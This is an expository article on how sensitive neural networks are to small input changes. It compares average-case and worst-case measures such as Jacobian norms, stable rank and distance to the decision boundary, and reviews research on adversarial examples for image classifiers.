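# Average-case and worst-case input sensitivity of neural networks

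## What input sensitivity is and how it can be summarised

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, an image classifier takes the brightness values of an image's pixels and returns a score for each category. A network's input sensitivity is how much its output changes when its input changes slightly. This matters in practice because cameras and microphones add noise, and because some people tamper with inputs on purpose. It also matters for theory, because a function that varies gently around the data is in one natural sense simpler than one that changes abruptly.

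No single number captures a network's input sensitivity, because the output change depends on the direction in which the input moves. Average-case sensitivity is the typical output change over random input directions, and worst-case sensitivity is the largest output change that any input change of a given length can cause. In trained networks, the worst case can be far larger than the average. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, trained a network to tell aeroplanes from cats in 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures. It labelled 95.2% of new pictures correctly, but for 86% of those correctly labelled pictures, the researchers found a change that flipped the label. In the example they print, the altered cat is hard to tell from the original. Random noise had far less effect. The network still correctly labelled one picture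 with noise so heavy that the aeroplane is difficult to make out.

The same researchers repeated the test on ResNet50, a much larger classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and labelled 70.8% of them correctly. For each correctly labelled photograph, they computed the direction in which the network's error rises fastest and moved along it until the label changed. This worked on 94.2% of the photographs, nearly always without altering any pixel value by more than a tenth of its range. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of those photographs, drawn from a ball ten times as wide as the successful change. Only 2.5% of the photographs changed label under any of the 2,000 random changes.

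### The Jacobian and its singular values

Write the network as a function f that takes d input coordinates and returns K outputs. For ResNet50, d is 150,528 (224 by 224 pixels in three colours) and K is 1,000. If δ is a small change to an input x, then

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ,

where J is the input-output Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the K outputs with respect to the d input coordinates at x. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as coordinate j changes. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network consists of flat pieces joined at edges, so the formula is exact until δ crosses an edge.

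Suppose a network has two inputs and two outputs, and its Jacobian J has the rows (6, 8) and (−0.8, 0.6). A step of length 1 in the direction (0.6, 0.8) changes the outputs by (10, 0), because 6 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.8 = 10 and the second row gives zero. A step of length 1 in the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) changes them by (0, 1). Any other step of length 1 combines these two, and the resulting output change has a length between 1 and 10. J therefore maps the circle of unit steps to an ellipse with half-axes 10 and 1.

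The stretch factors 10 and 1 are the singular values of J. The two input directions are its right singular vectors, and the two output directions, which here are the output axes, are its left singular vectors. Every matrix can be decomposed this way, whatever its shape. A matrix with K rows has at most K nonzero singular values, so for a classifier the size of ResNet50, with 150,528 inputs and 1,000 outputs, at least 149,528 of the 150,528 perpendicular input directions have no first-order effect on the output.

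Two norms each summarise the singular values in one number. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, 10 in the example. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, √101 or about 10.05. The squared entries of J have the same sum. Dividing the Frobenius norm by √d, where d is the number of inputs, gives the root mean square output change over random steps of length 1. In the example, d is 2 and this change is about 7.1, compared with 10 for the worst step of that length.

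### Sizes of perturbations, and margins

Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on how its size is measured. The Euclidean size is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinate changes. The maximum-coordinate size is the largest change to any one coordinate. The two measures can rank the same perturbations in opposite order. Changing every coordinate of a ResNet50 input by 0.01 gives a Euclidean size of 3.88 and a maximum-coordinate size of 0.01, while changing only one coordinate by 1 gives a size of 1 on both measures. Singular values are based on the Euclidean size. Work on attacks most often uses the maximum-coordinate size, according to *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024), so figures from the two literatures can rarely be compared directly.

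For a classifier, the most important output change is a change of label. A classifier's logits are the scores it assigns before turning them into probabilities, and the logit margin is the top class's logit minus the runner-up's. Some papers, including *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), instead subtract the best rival logit from the true class's, which makes the margin negative when the classifier is wrong. The distance to the decision boundary is the length of the smallest input change that alters the predicted label. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) stresses that the logit margin is measured in the output space and the distance in the input space. Confusing the two causes trouble because doubling every logit doubles the margin but does not move the boundary.

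Slope connects them. Suppose that in the two-by-two example the first score leads the second by 1. The gradient of this lead is the difference of the two rows, (6.8, 7.4), which has length about 10.05. The shortest step that closes the lead therefore has length 1/10.05, or about 0.1. If we instead measure a step by its largest change to any coordinate, the smallest step that closes the lead lowers both inputs by about 0.07.

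In a deep network, the slope changes between the input and the decision boundary, and computing the exact distance to the boundary is intractable in general, so researchers use bounds. The size of a successful attack's perturbation is an upper bound, because that perturbation crosses the boundary. A lower bound follows from the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of output change to input change over a set of inputs. Luo and colleagues show that no perturbation shorter than the logit margin divided by √2 times that constant can change the label. In the example, this guarantees that no perturbation shorter than 0.07 changes the label, while the true Euclidean distance to the boundary is 0.1.

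### Three choices behind every measure

Summarising a network's sensitivity as a single number requires choosing how to combine sensitivity across directions, how to combine it across inputs, and how large a perturbation to consider. Most disagreements about whether a network is robust arise because people make these choices differently.

Two definitions in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) isolate the choice about directions. Both consider perturbations Δ whose maximum-coordinate size is at most ε, and both average over data points x with true labels y:

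- adversarial loss: the average over (x, y) of the **maximum** over Δ of 1{f(x + Δ) ≠ y}
- noise-robust loss: the average over (x, y) of the **average** over Δ of 1{f(x + Δ) ≠ y}

Here f returns a label, and 1{…} equals 1 if the label is wrong and 0 otherwise. An average cannot exceed a maximum, so the noise-robust loss never exceeds the adversarial loss. A single Δ that causes a wrong label makes the adversarial loss at that point 1, however rare that Δ is.

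Some measures fall between the average and the worst case. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) pick a random subspace of m dimensions and look for the shortest label-changing perturbation inside it. With m = 1 the search follows a random line, and with m = d it gives the distance to the decision boundary. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) relaxes the worst-case requirement by letting a classifier fail on a small fraction ρ of perturbations. The ResNet50 test is also a hybrid, since it samples perturbations at random but counts a photograph as sensitive if any of 2,000 tries succeeds. Averaging over the same tries would have given a figure lower than 2.5%.

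Sensitivity also varies from input to input. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, averaged the Frobenius norm of J over test images. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, averaged the squared norm over training images and called the result geometric complexity. One could also take the largest value over the dataset or over the whole input space.

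A function's sensitivity depends heavily on the region of inputs considered. Novak and colleagues give the example of x³ sin(x), which looks far more complicated than x but is almost constant between −0.01 and 0.01, where x has a slope of 1. Similarly, a network can be flat around its data and steep where there are no data. As Dherin and colleagues point out, such a network has low geometric complexity but a high Lipschitz constant.

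An attacker normally looks for a separate perturbation for each input. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) instead found a single perturbation that changes the predicted label of most natural images. Because this perturbation isn't tailored to each image, the share of images it fools is at most the share that individually chosen perturbations of the same size could fool.

The Jacobian describes the limit of very small steps, whereas attacks and noise tests use steps of a definite length, and results can depend heavily on that length. Across nine two-category problems like the one with cats and aeroplanes, Sutton and colleagues took the test images that an attack could flip and again tried 2,000 random changes on each. When those changes were up to twice as long as the attack, a median of 0.17% of the images failed at least once. The figure rose to 2.6% at five times the length and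 40.6% at ten times.

The table places the common measures by these choices.

| Measure | Directions | Inputs | Size of perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm of J | average (root mean square, up to a factor √d) | one input | infinitesimal |
| Spectral norm of J | maximum | one input | infinitesimal |
| Mean Jacobian norm (Novak and colleagues) | average | average over test data | infinitesimal |
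| Geometric complexity (Dherin and colleagues) | average | average over training data | infinitesimal |
| Largest spectral norm on a dataset | maximum | maximum over data | infinitesimal |
| Lipschitz constant | maximum | maximum over a whole domain | any |
| Error rate under random noise | average | average over data | finite |
| Robust accuracy | maximum | average over data | finite |
| Mean distance to the decision boundary | maximum (the shortest route in any direction) | average over data | finite; the length is the result |

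Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest perturbations of a given size that an attack can find.

Studies can also differ in which outputs they differentiate. Novak and colleagues use the class probabilities, while Dherin and colleagues use the logits. When a classifier assigns nearly all the probability to one class, the probabilities barely change even if the logits are changing fast, so the same network can seem much less sensitive in one study than in the other. Novak and colleagues also tried the logits and found that the norm of the logits' Jacobian predicted test performance less well than that of the probabilities.

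### How the measures came into use

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first observing adversarial examples empirically, in 2013. They had expected a classifier that does well on new images to tolerate small perturbations, because these cannot change which object a picture shows. They optimised the input to increase the prediction error and found imperceptible changes that altered the prediction. They named the altered images adversarial examples.

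In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that adversarial examples arise mainly because networks are so linear, whereas earlier explanations had blamed nonlinearity and overfitting. They used this view to derive a fast way of constructing attacks. If they were right, the Jacobian at an input contains much of the information an attacker needs. Soon afterwards, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) compared worst-case and average-case sensitivity using two averages over the data, one for the smallest perturbation that changes the label and a matching one for random noise.

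Jacobian norms came into use largely as a penalty that engineers add to the training objective. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) credits Sokolić and colleagues (2017) and Hoffman and colleagues (2019) with the proposal to average the Jacobian's Frobenius norm over the training set to improve robustness and generalisation. Between those two papers, Novak and colleagues used the norm to describe functions that networks had already learned. They trained thousands of fully connected networks on four image datasets and found that networks with a lower Jacobian norm tended to have a smaller gap between training and test performance. They stated that they were studying typical behaviour, whereas adversarial research concerns very specific perturbations and a very specific kind of failure. They also warned against assuming that the correlation holds for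 tasks such as weather forecasting, where there may be no reason to expect the right answer to be insensitive to small changes in the input.

Dherin and colleagues then related the squared norm to the Dirichlet energy, a long-established measure of how much a function varies over a region. *On residual network depth* (2025) also uses this idea. It expresses the geometric complexity of a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, as that of a simpler base model plus a further term.

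Recent work looks at the whole list of singular values as well as their sum. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) reports that the image encoder Barlow Twins responds about equally to many input directions, while the encoders CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE respond mainly to a few. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) applies the same tool to language models, using Jacobians of a later internal state with respect to an earlier one. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose internal state has 4,096 coordinates, only about seven directions carry a perturbation from the first layer to the last.

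## The Frobenius norm and the spectral norm at a single input

The Frobenius norm F and the spectral norm S of J depend only on its singular values, so average-case and worst-case sensitivity are exactly related at a single input. If the singular values are s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ s_d, including zeros, then F² = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_d² and S = s₁.

Take a step u of length 1 in a random direction, with all directions equally likely. Let c₁, …, c_d be its components along the right singular vectors, which are the perpendicular input directions that J stretches by s₁, …, s_d. J multiplies each component by its singular value and sends the results to perpendicular output directions. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of the output change is

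‖Ju‖² = s₁²c₁² + s₂²c₂² + … + s_d²c_d².

The squared components of u add up to 1 because u has length 1. They all have the same mean because no direction is more likely than another, so each has mean 1/d. The mean square output change is therefore F²/d.

Someone who can choose the step does best by putting its whole length on the first direction, which gives a squared output change of S². Any other step spends some of its length on directions that J stretches no more than the first. Taking square roots and dividing gives

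worst case / average case = S / (F/√d) = √(d / stable rank), where the stable rank is F²/S².

In the two-by-two example with singular values 10 and 1, the stable rank is 1.01 and the ratio is √(2/1.01), or about 1.4.

The stable rank counts the input directions to which the network is sensitive, giving weak directions little weight. It equals k when J has k equal singular values and no other nonzero ones, and it approaches 1 as the largest singular value outgrows the rest. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024) shows that it always lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, which is the number of nonzero singular values. It can be much smaller than the ordinary rank. For example, if each singular value is half the one before, the stable rank stays below 4/3 however many singular values there are. A tiny change to the matrix can also make the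 ordinary rank jump by turning a zero singular value into a nonzero one. The stable rank varies continuously, which makes it more suitable for numerical work, according to *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015).

### The gap that every classifier has

The Jacobian of a network with K outputs has K rows, so its stable rank is at most K. The ratio of worst-case to average-case sensitivity is therefore at least √(d/K), and it is at most √d because the stable rank is at least 1. The table gives these limits for three common image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten categories) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories, at ResNet50's input size).

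| Dataset | Inputs d | Classes K | Smallest possible ratio | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 10 | 8.9 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10 | 17.5 | 55 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 1,000 | 12.3 | 388 |

The smallest possible ratio is lower for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10 because ImageNet has 49 times as many input dimensions but 100 times as many classes.

These limits depend only on the numbers of rows and columns in J, so they hold for every network of the given shape at every input where J is not zero, whether the network is untrained, trained or trained on random labels. In a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has 3,072 inputs and ten outputs, the ratio of the best direction's effect to that of a typical random one cannot be much lower than 18. A measured ratio of 18 is therefore no sign that training went wrong. Training can change the ratio only within a range whose upper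 end is √K times its lower end.

The ratio also does not measure the network's absolute sensitivity. Dividing every output by 1,000 divides both sensitivities by 1,000 and leaves the ratio unchanged.

When the output is a single number, J has one row, the gradient. F and S both equal the gradient's length, so the ratio is exactly √d. The training loss, which attackers usually try to raise, is one such output. For ResNet50, √d is 388, so to first order a random step ten times as long as a step along the gradient typically changes the loss about 1/39 as much.

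The ratio also depends on whether the outputs are logits or class probabilities. Novak and colleagues differentiate the class probabilities, which add up to 1, so the rows of the Jacobian add up to zero and at most K − 1 of its singular values are nonzero. For CIFAR-10 this raises the smallest possible ratio from 17.5 to 18.5. If the network splits nearly all the probability between two classes, one class gains what the other loses, and every output change lies along nearly the same line. The stable rank is then close to 1 and the ratio is close to √d. For the same network and input, the Jacobian of the logits can have a stable rank of nearly 10.

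### A small Frobenius norm limits the worst slope

Because the stable rank lies between 1 and K, the two norms satisfy

S ≤ F ≤ √K · S.

At a single input, a network with a small Frobenius norm F cannot be extremely steep in any direction, even though people commonly describe the Frobenius norm as an average-case quantity and the spectral norm as a worst-case one. The slope in the steepest direction is between F/√K and F, so F determines it to within a factor of 3.2 for ten classes and 32 for 1,000 classes, regardless of the number of inputs. The large gap between the average and the worst case appears only when one divides F by √d to get the effect of a typical step of length 1.

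The inequality lets us bound the steepest local slope using published Frobenius norms. In *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) trained a small MNIST classifier and measured a Frobenius norm of 32.9 on test images. Penalizing the norm during training reduced it to 1.1. They didn't report spectral norms, but with ten classes the typical spectral norm must have been at least 10.4 without the penalty and at most 1.1 with it. The penalty on the "average-case" norm therefore reduced the steepest local slope at least ninefold.

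Luo and colleagues derive a bound from the Lipschitz constant, and it has a local version in terms of F. If the logit margin is m, then to first order no step shorter than m/(√2 · F) changes the predicted label.

### Two Jacobians with the same Frobenius norm

Suppose two ten-class networks with 3,072 inputs both have F = 10 at some input. The "concentrated" network has one nonzero singular value, 10. The "spread" network has ten equal singular values of √10, or about 3.16.

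| | Concentrated | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 10, then zeros | ten of 3.16 |
| Frobenius norm | 10 | 10 |
| Spectral norm | 10 | 3.16 |
| Stable rank | 1 | 10 |
| Root mean square change for a random step of length 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Largest change for a step of length 1 | 10 | 3.16 |
| Ratio | 55 | 17.5 |
| Shortest step that changes the output by 1 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

An experimenter who adds random noise and measures only the mean square output change cannot tell these networks apart, although an attacker needs a step more than three times as long to produce the same change in the spread network. However, the amount the output change varies from trial to trial does depend on the stable rank. In the concentrated network, the change depends on a single component of the random step, which is often close to zero, so about 38% of steps produce less than half the root mean square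 change. In the spread network, ten components contribute and their fluctuations partly cancel, so fewer than 1% of steps fall below that level.

The stable rank can rise whether a network becomes less sensitive or more sensitive, so a high value is not a sign of safety. Ipsen and Saibaba point out that deleting a row from a matrix can raise its stable rank. Suppose that one logit has a slope of 10, nine others have a slope of 1, and all ten slopes are in perpendicular directions. The stable rank is then 1.09. If we remove the steep logit, the stable rank rises to 9, because the remaining slopes are all equal. If we instead raise the nine smaller slopes to 10, the stable rank rises to 10, although the network becomes far more sensitive to noise and its worst-case sensitivity is unchanged.

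A low stable rank can even help a network filter out noise. Let F and S now be the Frobenius and spectral norms of a matrix W, and let x be an input of length 1. Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every coordinate changes the output by a mean squared length of F², while the squared length of Wx is at most S². As Ipsen and Saibaba explain, the mean squared change is therefore at least the stable rank times the squared length of Wx. With 3,072 inputs, the noise is about 55 times as long as x. But if the stable rank is 1 and x lies along the sensitive direction, the noise changes the output by only about as much as x contributes. The matrix filters out most of the noise because it responds only to that direction, which also leaves it open to an attacker who perturbs the input along it.

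Hoffman and colleagues use random projections to estimate the Frobenius norm. They draw random unit vectors in the space of K outputs, multiply each by J, and average K times the squared lengths of the results to estimate F². *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) uses power iteration to find the spectral norm. The method starts from an input direction and applies J and its transpose in turn, rescaling each time, until the direction converges to the one that J stretches most.

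### Two conventions for random noise

Novak and colleagues estimate average-case sensitivity with F rather than F/√d because they fix the size of the noise differently.

They add Gaussian noise Δ whose coordinates are independent, with mean zero and the same variance, here written σ². Output i then changes by the sum over j of J_ij Δ_j. When this sum is squared, the products of two different coordinates average to zero, and the square of each coordinate averages to σ². Adding up over all outputs gives a mean square change of σ²F². This is not divided by d because the mean squared length of the noise, dσ², grows with the number of coordinates.

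In high dimensions, this Gaussian noise is almost the same as a random step of fixed length σ√d. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* quotes a standard bound that the noise's length differs from its mean by more than tσ with probability at most 2e^(−t²/2). For CIFAR-10, the mean length is about 55σ, so taking t = 5, fewer than one draw in 100,000 has a length more than about 9% from the mean. The paper also uses random vectors whose coordinates are each +1 or −1. These vectors all have length exactly √d, and the mean square output change they cause is exactly F².

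The conventions therefore differ only in whether one holds the size per coordinate or the total length constant:

| | Random direction (root mean square) | Best direction |
|---|---|---|
| Size σ per coordinate, total length σ√d | σF | σ√d · S |
| Total length r | rF/√d | rS |

In both rows, the second entry is √(d / stable rank) times the first. Comparing the random entry from the upper row with the best-direction entry from the lower one is misleading. With σ and r both equal to 1, these entries are F and S, and since S is never larger than F, the worst case appears to be no worse than the average. This happens because the comparison is between a random step of length √d and a chosen step of length 1.

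For networks with the same number of inputs, the choice of convention multiplies every average-case figure by the same constant, so it cannot change which network is more sensitive. It therefore doesn't affect the correlations that Novak and colleagues found within each dataset. Novak and colleagues scaled their inputs to have length √d, so noise of size σ per coordinate is always about σ times as long as the input.

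The choice between fixing a perturbation's size per coordinate and fixing its total length matters a great deal when the number of inputs varies. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, illustrate their argument with a single neuron that adds up d inputs with random weights of variance 1/d, a standard starting point for training. This neuron's gradient has length about 1 whatever d is, so F and S are both about 1. If the size per coordinate is fixed, the response to random noise stays the same as d grows, but the response to an attack grows like √d. If the total length is fixed, the response to noise shrinks like 1/√d and the response to an attack stays the same.

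Simon-Gabriel and colleagues hold the perturbation's size per coordinate constant, and they prove that the vulnerability of many standard deep networks before training then grows like √d. They chose this convention because it keeps the ratio of the image's length to the perturbation's length constant as resolution rises, which could correspond to a constant threshold of human perception. The convention is reasonable for images, but the √d growth depends on it.

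Attacks that limit the largest change to any coordinate follow the per-coordinate convention automatically, because their Euclidean length can grow like √d. They also change the comparison with random noise. For a single output, the best such attack moves every coordinate by the full σ in the direction that raises the output, so the contributions add up. Under random noise they would partly cancel, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note. If all entries of the gradient have the same magnitude, the attack changes the output √d times as much as random changes of ±σ typically do. If the output depends on only one coordinate, nothing cancels and the attack does no better than those random changes. The lower limit of √(d/K) thus applies to Euclidean size and can fail when one measures size by the largest coordinate.

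How the distance to an adversarial example appears to change with input dimension depends on how that distance is measured. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports attacks on residual networks with random weights, using random images of increasing size. As the input dimension n grew, the median Euclidean distance to an adversarial example stayed about constant, while the distance measured by the largest coordinate change fell roughly like 1/√n and the distance measured by the sum of all coordinate changes grew roughly like √n. When each distance was divided by the size of the input on the same measure, all three fell like 1/√n.

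The same issue affects how to read recent results on trained networks. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) resized the same photographs to several resolutions and trained separate classifiers for each. They measured the mean squared change per coordinate that an attack needed to fool a classifier on 90% of the images it had labelled correctly. For their most robust classifier of food photographs, this figure fell from 0.000316 at 64 by 64 pixels to 0.0000568 at 400 by 400. They concluded that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the number of input coordinates grows.

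Multiplying each figure by the number of inputs (12,288 and 480,000) and taking the square root gives the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which rose from 1.97 to 5.22. By that measure, the attack became harder. The two measures agree for some of their other classifiers. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained a ResNet50 without defences to recognise which of ten image generators had produced a picture. For that classifier, the length fell from 0.29 to 0.16, and it became easier to fool at higher resolution by both measures.

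## Why random perturbations miss the sensitive directions

The ratio √(d / stable rank) measures how much more a worst-case step changes the output than a random step of the same length. For a classifier, we can also measure how much longer a random step must be than a worst-case step to change the label.

The sensitivity of a two-class linear classifier can be calculated exactly. The classifier computes a score w·x + b, where w is a vector of d weights and b is a constant, and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The gradient of the score is w at every input, so the decision boundary is flat and the shortest path from x to the boundary runs along w, with length D = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

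Let c be the cosine of the angle between w and a random direction. A step of length t in that direction changes the distance to the boundary by t|c|, so a line in that direction meets the boundary at a distance of D/|c|. The mean of c² is 1/d, and in high dimensions c is approximately Gaussian, so half of all random directions have |c| below 0.674/√d. The median distance to the boundary along a random line is therefore about 1.48√d times the shortest distance. This factor is 82 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, and 575 for a ResNet50 input. The mean distance is infinite because lines almost parallel to the boundary meet it extremely far away.

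These figures are for steps that can go either way along the line. If a step can go only one way, half of all random directions lead away from the boundary. For 3,072 inputs, the shares of random steps that cross a flat boundary are as follows.

| Length of the step, in multiples of D | Share of random steps that cross |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in 70 million |
| 20 | 0.28% |
| 55 | 16% |
| 82 | 25% |
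| unlimited | 50% |

The share rises so abruptly because the proportion of directions whose cosine with w exceeds c falls roughly like e^(−dc²/2), where d is the number of inputs. Doubling d roughly squares an already small probability.

### When the limit applies to each coordinate

Goodfellow and colleagues made the linear argument for perturbations that change no coordinate by more than ε. They started from the limited precision of sensors. Digital images often use only 8 bits per pixel, which loses any detail smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so there is no good reason for a classifier to respond to smaller changes.

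The best perturbation of this kind matches the sign of every weight, so it raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or εmd, where m is the average absolute weight. With random signs, the root mean square change is only ε times the Euclidean norm of w. For weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution, the sum of the absolute weights is about 0.8√d times the Euclidean norm, which is about 44 times the norm for 3,072 inputs. To reach the boundary, each coordinate must therefore change about 66 times as much with the median random sign pattern as with the best one.

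Goodfellow and colleagues emphasise that the effect εmd can grow in proportion to the number of inputs d while ε stays fixed. This requires the average weight magnitude m to stay fixed too. If the Euclidean norm of w is fixed instead, as in the single-neuron example of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the effect grows only like √d. For Gaussian weights, the ratio of this effect to that of random signs grows like √d in both cases.

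A logistic regression model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% when the attack changed each pixel by a quarter of its range. Logistic regression is a linear classifier, so neither curvature nor any other property specific to deep networks could have contributed to this failure.

### Measured gaps for simple classifiers

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* measures an input's sensitivity to noise by its noise tolerance, the largest radius at which at most a chosen share of random steps changes the label. For linear classifiers and a share of 1%, the paper proves that the average noise tolerance is between 0.31√d and 1.07√d times the average distance to the boundary. The Gaussian approximation gives a more precise factor of √d/2.33, because 1% of random directions have a cosine above 2.33/√d. The predicted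 ratio is 12.0 for MNIST and 23.8 for CIFAR-10.

The paper also reports measurements for support vector machines, a type of classifier common before deep learning. One has a flat boundary, and the others have boundaries defined by quadratic or cubic polynomials. The researchers scaled all images to length 1 and tried 500 random directions per image.

| Task and classifier | Shortest label-changing step | Noise tolerance | Ratio |
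|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 4 and 5, linear | 0.08 | 0.97 | 12 |
| Digits 4 and 5, quadratic | 0.19 | 2.15 | 11 |
| Digits 4 and 5, cubic | 0.24 | 2.51 | 10 |
| Aeroplanes and cars, linear | 0.04 | 0.94 | 24 |
| Aeroplanes and cars, quadratic | 0.03 | 0.73 | 24 |
| Aeroplanes and cars, cubic | 0.04 | 0.89 | 22 |

The ratios are close to the predictions, although the shortest steps for aeroplanes and cars are so small that rounding alone could shift those ratios by 10% or more. Curving the boundary hardly changed the ratio. On the digits, the cubic classifier was three times as hard to attack as the linear one and tolerated 2.6 times as much noise. A classifier can therefore become much more robust to both attacks and noise while the ratio between the two stays close to the value predicted from the number of inputs.

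The noise in these tests was large. An aeroplane or car picture was on average only 0.39 away from the nearest training picture of the other class, but the linear classifier tolerated random perturbations of size 0.94, almost the norm of the picture itself.

### Searching a small random subspace

Fawzi and colleagues studied perturbations restricted to a random subspace, a case between searching along one random line and searching without restriction. They proved that, for a linear classifier with d input dimensions, the shortest step that changes the label within a random m-dimensional subspace is about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest such step overall.

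The proof uses the projection of w onto the subspace, which is the best direction for a step confined to that subspace. On average, projecting a vector onto a random m-dimensional subspace preserves a fraction m/d of its squared length. The projection of a unit vector along w therefore has a length of about √(m/d), and the shortest step within the subspace has a length of about D√(d/m). The preserved fraction varies little between subspaces when m is large but a great deal when m = 1, which is why distances along single random lines vary so widely.

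In a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the shortest step is only √100, or ten, times as long as the shortest step overall. For a CIFAR-10 image, 1% is about 31 dimensions. Each of 31 random axes has a cosine of only about 1/55 with w, but an attacker can choose the sign and size of the movement along each axis so that all 31 contributions add up. Their combined effect is √31, or about 5.6, times that of a typical single axis.

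If the 31 random axes are tried one at a time, the best typically meets the boundary at about 24 times the shortest distance, compared with ten times for the best combination of them. Finding a direction as good as that combination would take tens of millions of random draws. The perturbation's effectiveness therefore comes mostly from optimising within the subspace, even though the subspace is chosen at random. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that a classifier highly vulnerable to attack is also vulnerable to noise that is mostly random and only mildly adversarial.

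They illustrated this with a subspace made of combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at different positions and sizes. It had one dimension for every 228 pixel values. A combination of these words too faint to notice made a network label a picture as a pineapple. This subspace was not random in the sense the theorem requires, so the example shows only that the result can hold approximately when the theorem's assumptions are not met.

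### How flat the boundary must be

A random step has to travel a long way before it reaches a deep network's decision boundary, and the boundary can bend over that distance, so Fawzi and colleagues needed a condition on its curvature. At each point on the boundary between two classes, they consider the largest ball that touches the boundary there without crossing it, on whichever side has less room. They define the curvature as 1/R, where R is the smallest radius among these balls, so a flat boundary has zero curvature.

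Their theorem extends the factor √(d/m) to curved boundaries, up to constants, if R is at least about 5d/m times the distance D. For a search through 1% of the dimensions, this means R must be at least about 500D. The shortest step in the subspace is then about 10D long and runs mostly sideways. Over a sideways distance t, a surface with radius R departs from its tangent plane by about t²/(2R). With t = 10D and R = 500D, the departure is about 0.1D, so the boundary stays close to where a flat one would be.

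The condition is much stricter for a single random direction. With 3,072 inputs, R must be more than 15,000 times D. If the boundary bends towards the input more sharply than this, random steps can reach it much sooner than the √d estimate, and if it bends away, they may never reach it. The condition applies only to the boundary between each pair of classes, so the sharp corners where three classes meet don't violate it.

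Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four networks, using 1,000 images for each. For each image, they drew a new random subspace and searched for the shortest step that changed the label, both within the subspace and without restriction. The table gives the mean ratio of the two lengths, divided by √(d/m), so a value of 1 matches the prediction exactly. LeNet is a small early image network, while VGG-F and VGG-19 are larger networks trained on ImageNet.

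| Network and dataset | m = d/4 | m = d/16 | m = d/100 | Standard deviation at d/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 0.08 |

All the means are within 10% of the prediction. A flat boundary would also produce the wide spread for MNIST, because the subspace there has only about eight dimensions and the share of w it captures varies by chance. For the two ImageNet networks, the subspace has about 1,500 dimensions and chance explains almost none of the 4% excess, so their boundaries are probably not quite flat.

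This evidence supports the subspace result well but doesn't cover a single random direction, because the smallest subspaces in the table have 1% of the dimensions. Curvature is difficult to compute directly in high dimensions, so Fawzi and colleagues instead plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundaries and found them nearly flat except at the corners. From the curvature in one set of slices, they estimated that the condition holds for m as small as a thousandth of d. But a slice can miss sharp bends in other directions. The search for each shortest step could also have missed a shorter one, which could make the ratio too high or too low.

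### The two-ball model

The results so far take the distance D as given, so they explain why random steps miss a nearby boundary but not why an accurate classifier would have a boundary so close to most of its inputs. Sutton and colleagues built a model in which high accuracy, vulnerability to attack and resistance to noise appear together.

Each of two classes occupies a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The centres lie at −a and +a on the first coordinate axis, so they are 2a apart and the balls overlap if a is less than 1. The classifier looks only at the sign of the first coordinate. The data need not fill the balls evenly, but their density can nowhere exceed A times that of an even spread. In the journal version of their paper, Sutton and colleagues prove three bounds:

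- **Accuracy:** the classifier labels a random data point correctly with probability at least 1 − ½A(1 − a²)^(d/2).
- **Vulnerability:** for r between a and 1 + a, some perturbation no longer than r makes the label wrong with probability at least 1 − ½A(1 − (r − a)²)^(d/2).
- **Rarity:** if r is greater than a, a random perturbation from a ball of radius r makes the label wrong with probability at most A(1 − (a/(1 + r))²)^(d/2).

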